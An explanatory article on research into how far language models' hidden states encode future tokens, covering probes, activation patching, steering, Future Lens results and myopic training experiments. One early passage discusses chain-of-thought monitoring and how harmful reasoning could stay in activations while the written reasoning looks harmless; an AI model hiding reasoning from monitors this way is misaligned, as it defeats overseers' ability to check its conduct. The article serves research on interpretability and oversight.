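# Information about future tokens in language models' hidden states, and training that strengthens it

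## Hidden states, visible tokens and what would count as a plan

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text. To compute these probabilities from the text, the model produces thousands of intermediate numbers for each token. Researchers have found that these numbers often carry information about tokens the model has not written yet. Experiments can test how far ahead this information reaches, whether the model uses it and whether other kinds of training add to it. These questions matter to anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached an answer, because the model may have done some of the work before writing the first word of that reasoning.

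### One prefix, from tokens to probabilities

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) follows the prefix "Madison Square Garden is located in" through one such transformer, GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. The model continues the prefix with "New", "York", "City".

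The model first turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the layers then revise these vectors in order. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector without looking at the others. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

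state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector that a position holds after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this state as a running sum. After layer 20, it is the token's original vector plus the outputs of twenty attention modules and twenty feed-forward networks. This sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass information to each other by writing to it and reading from it, and what one layer writes stays until another layer deletes it. They also found that the vectors for input and output tokens mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions,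 so the state above "in" has room for much more than the word "in" and a guess at what follows it.

At the top of the stack, a final matrix turns the 4,096 numbers above "in" into 50,400 scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "New" gets the highest probability. The same readout works on earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced this method as the "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT*, found that the predictions converge gradually on the final distribution and often come close to it long before the last layer. At every layer, the readout covers only the next token, so it would not show whether the state above "in" also contains "York".

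### Two channels from one position to the next

After the model produces "New", it runs again at that token's position. What it computed at the position of "in" can reach this one through two channels.

One channel is the token itself. "New" joins the text, where anyone can read it, and enters the network at the first layer like any other word. This channel is narrow, because a choice among 50,400 tokens carries at most about 16 bits.

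The other is the stored activations. At every layer, the attention module computes a key vector and a value vector from each hidden state, and the software keeps them in memory. At later positions, the module compares each position's own vector with the stored keys and takes in a weighted mix of the values. This is the only path inside the network from one position to another, and people cannot read it because it consists of long lists of unlabeled numbers.

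As nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, a layer can read only the activations that the same layer stored at earlier positions. Suppose that a representation of "York" forms in layer 14 at the position of "in". Layers 15 to 28 at the position of "New" can read it, but layers 1 to 14 cannot, even though it is already in memory. Later layers therefore read more refined information but have fewer layers left to process it. The restriction exists so that hardware can process all positions of a text in parallel during training, one layer at a time.

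Information in the activations can therefore only move upwards. To get from a high layer back to a low one, it has to leave the network as a token and come in again at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading models' reasoning on this fact. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Because the network has a limited number of layers, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. On hard tasks, the model therefore has to use its own text as working memory, and by default that text is in a language that people understand. A human or automated monitor can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

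The argument applies only to long chains of steps. Whatever fits within the depth of the network can stay in the activations, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can look harmless when the harmful part fits there. They expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning in their activations. Information about future tokens therefore matters for interpreting chains of thought. If the hidden state at the start of the reasoning already determines the answer, the text that follows may be closer to a justification than to a derivation.

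The stored activations are hidden only in the sense that a reader of the text doesn't have the results of the model's calculation. They contain no facts beyond the text and the model's weights, so one could discard them, run the model again over the same tokens and get the same numbers.

### What the training objective asks for

The standard objective, next-token prediction, takes the tokens x₁ … xₜ of some real text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token, xₜ₊₁. The score at that position doesn't depend on xₜ₊₂. The hidden state still often contains more than what helps predict xₜ₊₁, partly because training also sends corrections for errors at later positions back through attention to earlier ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) notes that one could reasonably expect the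 hidden state to contain only what helps with the next token. Multi-token objectives also score predictions of more distant tokens directly.

### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small model, often a single linear map, trained to predict some property from hidden states while the language model stays fixed. To test whether the state above "in" contains "York", researchers would collect states from many prefixes, pair each with the token the model wrote two places later, train the probe on most of the pairs and score it on the rest.

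A high probe score suggests that the hidden state contains the information in a form the probe can extract. But a flexible probe may instead compute the answer from other information in the state. One check that Barez and colleagues describe is a control task, which involves training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the state may contain it in a form the probe can't extract.

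A probe's score, however high, doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy recovered a property well above chance even where it was distributed as random noise, and concluded that networks encode properties incidentally. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a common belief that linear probes pick out features the model uses while complex ones may not, which seems too generous to linear probes.

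Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its activations, and writes them over the corresponding ones in a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one component's activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark, and the model uses that information.

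Copying activations from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the answer depends on two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but spoiling either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but spoiling only one does nothing. Backup components can also take over when the experimenter disrupts the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is. Finally, a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts, and its results don't support conclusions about prompts unlike them.

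Effects on later tokens are harder to interpret. Replacing the state above "in" with one from a prefix about the Louvre will probably make the next token "Paris", and everything after that may simply follow from the visible word. Testing whether the state acts on later tokens through the stored activations requires holding the words in between fixed, as Pal and colleagues do in their comparison.

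Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state during generation to push the output in a chosen direction. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) average the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", do the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", multiply the difference between the averages by 1.5 and add the result to the state at a single token. They reason that changing this state could change the rhyme predictably only if the state represented the coming rhyme.

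That inference is reasonable, but steering shows what the later layers do with an altered state that the model may never enter unaided. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this. Prompts can produce only countably many states in a continuous space, so a steered state almost surely matches none of them, even when the steering vector is a difference of averages like the one above. The theorem rules out only exact matches, and a steered state close to one that a prompt can produce might behave much like it. Still, a patched-in state has the advantage that the model did produce it, though in another context.

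### Decodable, used, planned for

The methods support claims of different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The weakest claim is that a later token can be decoded from an earlier hidden state. In "Madison Square Garden is located in New York", for example, a probe can predict "York" from the hidden state at "in". A stronger claim is that the model uses this information when it writes "York". It might not, since at "New" it can work out "York" afresh from the text so far, in which case the earlier information has no effect. The strongest claim is that the model plans for the later token, so that its representation of that token influences the words it writes before it.

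Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, have a neat counterexample to anyone who infers planning from decoding. Consider a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the 6 from the state at the 0, yet the task needs no planning, since adding two to the last number is enough at every step. Any text that runs on predictably has this property. The gap between decoding and use turned up in an experiment of theirs as well: probes could often tell which animal a model was about to introduce into a story, but replacing the state at the end of the prompt with one from another story, at all layers, brought in the other story's animal in under 10 percent of cases. (The choice may also have depended on states that they left alone.)

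They therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at some position n + k, where k is greater than 1, that is, later than the very next token.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, in other words words that prepare a place for it.

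Their example of meeting only the first is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have a representation of Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But anyone could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital. By contrast, the natural continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun to come, and if a representation of "accountant" causes that choice, that is backward planning.

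Other researchers define planning slightly differently. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of the later token. They require causation only for successful planning, in which the words in between must also raise the probability of the goal. That increase in probability provides a way to measure backward planning. Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), look for an internal feature that encodes the future token, then test whether suppressing it changes the tokens that come before the future token. This is easier to check, but a change in the earlier tokens doesn't show that they help prepare for the later one.

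By any of these standards, the Madison Square Garden prefix is better suited to studying decoding than planning. "New York City" is a single name that spans three tokens, so choosing "New" for the sake of "York" is hard to distinguish from spelling out a name already retrieved. The same objection applies to Hanna and Ameisen's example "an accountant", which a model might treat as one long word. They respond with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the verb has to agree with a number the model has not yet written. It is much less plausible that the model treats this whole phrase as a unit.

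## Future Lens: reading several later tokens from one hidden state

In 2023, Pal and colleagues tried to predict the next few tokens GPT-J-6B would generate, using only one of its hidden states at a time. They didn't call the result planning. Their paper is a good starting point because it compares several ways of reading the same state, and the differences between the results help show where a correct prediction comes from.

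### Two linear maps and two transplants

Let h be the hidden state at the token "in" at some layer. Let y₀ be the probability distribution from which the model picks "New", y₁ the distribution from which it picks "York" one step later, y₂ the one for "City", and so on. Each method estimates one of these distributions from h.

The simplest is a linear map g from h to a score for each token in the vocabulary:

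softmax(g(h)) ≈ y_N

Another linear map, f, predicts the state that the model will hold N positions later, after its last layer, and the model's own readout then turns that state into probabilities:

f(h) ≈ final-layer state N positions later

Pal and colleagues trained separate maps for each of the 28 layers and for each N from 0 to 3. They used 100,000 positions from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on.

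The remaining two methods use GPT-J as the decoder. Its weights may store how a phrase like "New York City" continues, so a small cue in the hidden state could be enough for the model to produce the whole phrase. A linear map would lack that stored knowledge. Future Lens runs GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaces the last token's hidden state with h at the layer h came from. The prompt doesn't suggest New York, so if the model becomes more likely to produce "New York City", h probably contained something that led to it.

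A failed transplant might only mean that the prompt was a poor one, so they also trained prompts for the purpose. A learned prompt c consists of ten vectors that need not correspond to any words. With GPT-J's weights frozen, training adjusts these vectors, separately for each layer, to minimise

KL( G(c, w₁ … w_N | h) ; y_N )

Here G(… | h) is the model's output with h transplanted onto the end of c, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The tokens w₁ … w_N are the ones the model generated in the original run. To test for "York", the experimenters place "New" after the prompt, and to test for "City" they place "New York" there. They do the same with the fixed prompts, but the linear maps are given none of these words.

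### The scores

Pal and colleagues tested all four methods on 1,000 further positions. For both training and testing, they kept only positions where GPT-J correctly predicted the real text's next token. A prediction counts as a hit when the method's top token is the one GPT-J ranked first in the original run. The table gives the percentage of hits at each method's best layer, and each distance is labeled with the corresponding word from the running example.

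| Method | Sees the words in between | "New" (N = 0) | "York" (N = 1) | "City" (N = 2) | Next token (N = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | no | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to later state | no | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Fixed prompt | yes | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Learned prompt | yes | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The main result is that the learned prompt scored 48.4 percent at N = 1. For comparison, a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, scored 20.1 percent at the same distance using counts from 900,000 documents.

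The learned prompt did about as well on multi-token names as on everything else (44, 42 and 37 percent at the three distances), so the result doesn't depend on stock phrases like "New York City". Its advantage over the linear maps was largest after long tokens and lowercase words. The linear maps did better only after capitals with no space before them, a group of about two dozen test tokens.

Accuracy also rose steeply with the model's confidence in its next token. At N = 1, the learned prompt was right 26 percent of the time when that confidence was below 30 percent, 57 percent when it was between 30 and 60, 77 percent when it was between 60 and 90, and 95 percent when it was above 90. Pal and colleagues suggest that the decoded tokens are therefore trustworthy when the model is confident.

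The Future Lens is a visual tool that uses the learned prompts to show the four tokens that each hidden state in a prompt seems to predict. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the states at the last word yield places such as Australia or Boston in the early layers, and many of them yield "Back to the Future" in the later layers.

### How much of "York" comes from the state

Holding the words in between fixed prevents the transplanted hidden state from affecting later predictions by changing the next word, but those words also give the decoder a very large hint about the later tokens.

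With the fixed prompts, accuracy at N = 1 is 20.8 percent. This is indistinguishable from the bigram model's 20.1 percent, since with 1,000 test positions chance can move such figures by two or three points either way. Accuracy then rises to 30.0 percent at N = 2 and 36.5 percent at N = 3. Information held in a single state should become less useful further ahead, and the linear maps, which have only the state, do get worse at every step. The rise in the transplanted runs may come from the original words the decoder can see, which increase with distance and number three by N = 3. Future Lens gives no baseline for a guess from two or three visible words.

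For the learned prompt at N = 1, a method that sees only "New" can do no better than a perfect table of which token most often follows each token. A bigram model counted from 900,000 documents should be close to such a table for ordinary text. Its score suggests that, roughly, 20 points of the 48.4 percent could come from the visible word and 28 need the hidden state. The state's share is probably somewhat smaller, because the targets are GPT-J's own top choices, which are likely to be more regular than human text, and the positions are ones where the text was easy to predict. A table counted from GPT-J's output at such positions might well score above 20 percent. A better control would use the same learned prompt, followed by "New", but with a state from an unrelated text.

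Even those 28 points don't prove that the state contains "York". The state above "in" also contains the word "in", and "in New" narrows down the next word more than "New" alone does. The state probably contains something about Madison Square Garden too. GPT-J could use this information and the visible "New" to work out "York" after the transplant, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a state that already contained "York".

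The linear maps avoid the problem of the visible word, but the choice of test positions creates a similar one. GPT-J predicted the next token correctly at every test position, so "New" can nearly always be read from the state (the map to later states recovers it 98 percent of the time). A linear map could therefore learn to read "New" from the state and return its usual successor. That would give it about the bigram score, and the better of the two maps scores 9 points higher. This difference is well outside chance, but it is a considerably smaller effect than 48 percent suggests.

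The rise in accuracy with the model's confidence is also inconclusive. Text tends to be formulaic where the model is nearly certain of its next token, so a visible word such as "New" is also a better clue to the tokens that follow.

Pal and colleagues found that the learned prompt works best around layer 14, while accuracy for the next token peaks at the last layer. They take this as a sign that information about later tokens is in the middle layers. The visible words are the same for every layer, so they can't explain the peak, which is further evidence that the state contributes something. But part of the decline after the middle layers comes from the method, because later positions can attend to a state only in the layers above it. A state placed at layer 25 has three layers left to influence "York", and one placed at layer 28 has none, whatever it contains.

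So a single hidden state in GPT-J contains some information about the token after next, beyond what the next token's identity would supply. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-J uses this information in the original run, where "Madison Square Garden" is still in the context.

### Further ahead in ordinary text

Pal and colleagues stopped at four tokens and tested one model. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked further ahead in three newer models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They had the models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile and trained linear probes on 1,000 of them to predict the token k places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with k. By k = 8, accuracy at every layer of all three models had dropped to the level of a unigram baseline, which uses only overall token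 frequency.

Ma and Rui ran this test as a control for their work on rhyming couplets, where a probe can identify the rhyme word about eight tokens early. They conclude that such representations are not a general property of the residual stream, but a null result from probes this large is weak evidence for that. For a Qwen3 model with 5,120 numbers per state and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, a linear probe has nearly 780 million weights. The 1,000 passages yield perhaps 100,000 training examples, in which rare words would hardly ever appear. The result shows that any information these states contain about the eighth token is hard to extract, but it doesn't show that they contain none.

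Comparing against token frequency is still a sensible precaution, because a readout can score well by predicting common tokens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, compared a newer readout method with the logit lens. A heavily pruned version of the new method beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions over 60 test prompts included only nine different tokens, all of them commas, spaces and similar filler. A frequency baseline catches this kind of error, but not the one that matters at short distances, where a probe can decode the next token and use it to guess the one after. A bigram comparison like Pal and colleagues' is the better check for that.

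### Measuring shared information instead

Predicting exact tokens is a demanding test, because a hidden state may contain information about the coming text, such as its grammar or direction, without determining any one word. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this more general dependence. They trained small transformers, some on sentences from an artificial grammar and others on puzzles that involve finding a path through a graph.

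The token probes were two-layer networks, trained on the grammar to predict each later token from the hidden states of the whole prefix at all layers. They clearly beat random guessing only for the very next token, and beyond that their accuracy hardly changed with distance. Other probes, which predicted later hidden states, had about the same error at every distance.

They also object to probe scores in principle, because a score depends on how hard the target is to predict as well as on how much information the state carries about it. Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 10, drawn at random. One target is always 0, and another equals X half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe that reads X predicts the constant target perfectly and makes many errors on the other, even though X carries no information about the constant and roughly 1.66 bits about the other target.

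The 1.66 bits are mutual information, the measure they use in place of probe accuracy. For two variables A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

summed over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If A and B are independent, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the sum. The more that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, the larger the sum.

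Estimating these probabilities requires counting how often each pair of values occurs. Hidden states can't be counted directly, because the states of a grammar prefix contain about 135,000 numbers and almost never repeat, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compress them into codes. An encoder network turns all the states of a prefix into one vector and replaces it with the nearest of 256 standard vectors, which serve as the codes. A decoder network is trained with the encoder to rebuild the original states from the code, so that the codes preserve as much information as possible. Another such network assigns each later final-layer state one of 64 codes, and pairs of codes can then be counted. The absolute values of the resulting mutual information estimates mean little because they depend on the number of codes, so each estimate is divided by the largest in the same comparison. In tests on artificial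 data with known mutual information, the estimates ranked the cases correctly.

In the grammar, the prefix shares more information with the state that determines the next token than with any later state. It shares about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later. Ma and Rui saw a similar decline in ordinary text, though the sizes of the two measures aren't comparable.

The graph puzzles gave a different pattern. Each prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In the short version, the path has two intermediate nodes, and the prefix shares more information with the second than with the first. In the long version, which has four intermediate nodes, the shared information stays fairly high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model spends part of its computation on later steps and perhaps works backwards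 from the goal.

For at least the short puzzles, a simpler explanation is that the state only records the goal's neighbours, which would produce the same pattern. By construction, exactly two connections touch the goal, one from each of two correct paths, while at least four touch the start. Scanning the list for "2", the goal, therefore narrows the last step to two candidates without searching for a path.

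The same explanation covers part of their most striking result. Each puzzle has two correct paths and at least one decoy that starts at node 1 and never reaches the goal. When a model wrote one correct path, the prefix states shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with a decoy in the short puzzles, and about 1.5 times as much in the long ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model keeps alternatives open, and it does show that hidden states can contain information about correct continuations that the model never writes. But the unused path also ends next to the goal and the decoy doesn't, so states that recorded the goal's neighbours would again share more information with the unused path than with the decoy.

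Repeating these experiments with models trained to predict several tokens at once showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. The multi-token models solved more of the long puzzles (85 percent against 60) and had a higher ratio of unused path to decoy there, at 1.8. On the short puzzles, they solved slightly fewer and had a slightly lower ratio. On the grammar, their shared information declined only a little more slowly.

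Mutual information corrects for how variable the target is, but it has the same basic limitation as a probe. The model computes each later state by attending to the same prefix, so earlier and later states would share information even if the model had prepared nothing in advance. The full hidden states of a prefix are also enough to reconstruct its text, so they contain everything the text reveals about what follows. The measure is informative only because the compression discards most of this information, and the result therefore depends on what the compression keeps. For the short puzzles, the compression reduces about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the error in the rebuilt states is three quarters the size of the states themselves. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

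### Traits of a whole response

Some features of a text may be predictable over much greater distances than its individual words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for these in the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They worked with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions, and tried to predict six traits of the coming response:

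- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question, after first explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

Their probes were networks with one hidden layer. They predicted all six traits well above chance, and did better on chat models than on base models, especially for length and number of steps. Small probes were enough, since accuracy levelled off at between 8 and 32 hidden units. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another for the same task, though less well. Within a model family, larger models gave better results. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes.

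Dong and colleagues define "response planning" as the success of such a probe, but most of these traits depend heavily on the prompt. A question about why oceans matter will get a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a difficult medical question makes a wrong answer more likely. Someone who had read only the prompts could therefore predict length and correctness to some extent, and a probe could do the same by recovering the question's type or difficulty from the hidden state. Dong and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing, which can't separate this from a decision about the response. Hidden states from a different model reading the same prompts would be a more useful baseline, since only the accuracy that the first model's own states add beyond it could reflect that model's particular choices.

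Dong and colleagues also probed for two of the traits, the choice of animal and the correctness of the answer, throughout the response. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. The researchers describe this as an overall plan, then local word-by-word writing, then renewed clarity. But the dip could come from the probes rather than the model, because the probes were trained on states at the end of the prompt, and states in the middle of a sentence may store the same information in another form.

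Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information affects what the model writes, which they call a primary challenge for further work. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They gave the models 1,000 opening sentences from a collection of children's stories, asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more. Their probe did about as well as the original on Llama-3-8B, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7. It scored near 0.6 on the 8B and 32B Qwen3 models and below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

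The patching test produced the other story's animal in under 10 percent of cases and left the animal unchanged in over 70 percent. The test covered every layer, so the low success rate can't be due to patching the wrong one. Chance could explain even the few successes. If a patch merely disturbed the model and made it switch at random to one of the other three common animals, about a third of the switches would match the other story's animal. Since the animal changed in fewer than 30 percent of cases, random switching would produce matches in up to 10 percent.

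This is good evidence that the state the probe reads doesn't determine the animal by itself. It is weaker evidence that the model had made no choice at that point, because the original opening sentence was still in the context and the model could attend to it at every later token. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B, the one model they share with the earlier study. In Future Lens, Pal and colleagues put a state into a prompt with no competing story, so even a weak cue could show up in the output, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's patch had to outweigh a complete story about something else.

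Their other objection doesn't depend on the patching. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage where a father and daughter are polishing a car. Nearly any animal can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't prepare for a fox in particular. Even if a hidden state at the end of the prompt had determined the animal, this sentence would show no sign of backward planning.

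## Myopic training: whether models compute what only later tokens need

The state above "in" contains some information about "York", yet the loss at that position scores only the prediction of "New". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) offer two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features that are useless for the next token because they help at later positions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to help later as well. To distinguish the two, they trained models without any incentive for pre-caching and measured how much worse those models performed.

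### How an error at one position changes the computation at another

Training computes a loss at every position. The loss ℓⱼ at position j is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient of the summed losses shows how to change the weights to reduce the sum fastest. A transformer uses the same weights θ at every position, but the derivation is easier if each position i has its own copy, θᵢ. Position j can attend to earlier positions but not to later ones, so ℓⱼ depends only on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ. The gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

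∇ℓ = Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

In a grid with a row for each i and a column for each j, the terms of the first sum lie on the diagonal and improve each position's own prediction. The second sum contains the off-diagonal terms, which change the computation at position i to reduce the loss at a later position j.

Suppose a model is training on the phrase "in New York" and gives "York" too low a probability after "New". The gradient from that error flows back through the keys and values that the position at "New" attended to, including those at "in", and reaches the computation that produced the hidden state at "in". Training can therefore make that state more useful for predicting "York", even though the loss at "in" doesn't depend on "York".

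This incentive applies to activations, not to the choice of words. The training text is fixed, so a prediction at one position never changes the words that follow. The 2023 Alignment Forum post *how llms are and are not myopic* concludes that standard training gives a model no incentive to predict tokens that make the rest of the text easier to predict. A model can still learn to write text that leads up to a later word by imitating human writers, who do this.

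### Removing the incentive

Myopic training drops the off-diagonal terms of the gradient. When a position attends to earlier hidden states, the software treats those states as constants, so the gradient of the loss at that position doesn't flow back through them. The loss still trains the matrices that turn those states into keys and values. A myopic model can therefore learn to find useful information in earlier states, but training never changes those states to make them more useful to later positions.

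Wu and colleagues call weights θ̃ myopic if, with the past computed by θ̃, no other weights would do better at the current predictions:

θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ

The myopia gap is the lowest total loss any myopic model can reach minus the lowest that any model can reach. A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough for this architecture and data.

A small gap could still hide a lot of pre-caching if its benefits to later predictions barely exceeded its cost to current ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also define the local myopia bonus of a particular trained model with weights θ*:

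max over θ of Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ) ]

This measures how much better a second set of weights could predict the next token, using the trained model's states for earlier tokens, if it didn't have to prepare anything for later tokens.

Myopic training provably converges to myopic weights under conditions such as convexity, but neural networks don't meet those conditions. Dropping the off-diagonal gradient terms may also make training slower or less stable, so some of a measured gap between myopic and ordinary training may not come from pre-caching.

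### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task around it. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer. It matters only at the next ten positions, and only if the switch is on at one of them. A model with two layers could solve the task in two ways:

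| | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | compute sin(10xₙ) and store it | nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | read the ten previous sines | read the ten previous numbers |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | add up the sines, or return xₙ | compute ten sines and add them up, or return xₙ |

Brute force is much harder than pre-caching, because one feed-forward network has to compute a rapidly varying function of ten numbers at once instead of the sine of one number at a time.

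Linear probes showed that the ordinary models pre-cached. The embedding contained only xₙ. After layer 1, the probes could recover sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines, and after layer 2 they could also recover the ten earlier ones. Those ten all lay along a single direction in the final state, as they would if the model had stored their sum there. The probes can't have computed the sines themselves, because sin(10x) repeats every time x grows by 0.63 and has almost no linear relation to x.

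Myopic models of the same size failed. The table gives the error (Huber loss, which is less sensitive to large errors than squared error) divided by p. A model that always answered zero when the task asks for the sum would score 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 0.01, the ordinary model computed a given sine even though there was a 90 percent chance that no later position would use it.

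In a less contrived case, Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Ordinary and myopic training both gave perfect or near-perfect results when one number had at most three digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99 percent of the time and the myopic model 26 percent. Extra padding zeros improved the ordinary model's results but worsened the myopic model's.

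### The cost of myopia in ordinary text

For language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million text passages, each cut to 64 tokens. They compared four models by cross-entropy, which is the loss ℓⱼ averaged over all positions:

| Model | What it can read from earlier positions | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | states trained to help later positions too | 3.28 |
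| Myopic | states trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | the ordinary model's states, kept fixed | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94 percent as much. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size don't prepare for later tokens to a significant extent and mostly leave breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current token that also help predict later ones.

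That conclusion seems too strong, because almost any improvement to a language model looks small next to the benefit of seeing the context at all. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained standard transformers of several sizes, and going from 831 million to 1.68 billion parameters reduced the loss by only 0.08. The comparison is rough because the data and text lengths were different, but a developer would not ignore a difference of 0.12.

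The low bonus doesn't rule out pre-caching either. It means that preparing for later tokens only slightly worsens the prediction of the next one. Hidden states have plenty of unused room, so the model may be able to store information for later while losing almost nothing it needs now.

Wu and colleagues measured the loss at each position on text from books, and the results fit this reading. The myopic model did slightly better at the start of a sequence, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and then quickly fell behind. If the gap keeps growing beyond 64 tokens, results from the short passages understate it.

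### Larger models and longer texts

Wu and colleagues then trained eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million passages of 64 tokens. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They suggest that the larger models plan for the future in a way the small ones cannot.

This inference is uncertain because the Pythia runs started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints. The dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. The models had already learned whatever pre-caching they do, so the experiment measured how much performance they lost when training stopped supporting it. This could understate the gap if the old features survived, or overstate it if a model trained myopically from the beginning would have found other solutions.

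The number of training steps also varied with model size. The 2.8-billion-parameter model used batches of 64 passages and the 70-million-parameter model used batches of 512, so the larger model took eight times as many steps over the same data, at a learning rate only a third lower. It could therefore move further from its checkpoint, which alone could have widened the gap.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal runs at the AI company Conjecture that may avoid both problems. The runs compared four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with settings tuned separately for each architecture. The performance loss from myopia was minimal at the smallest size and grew with scale. But the post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

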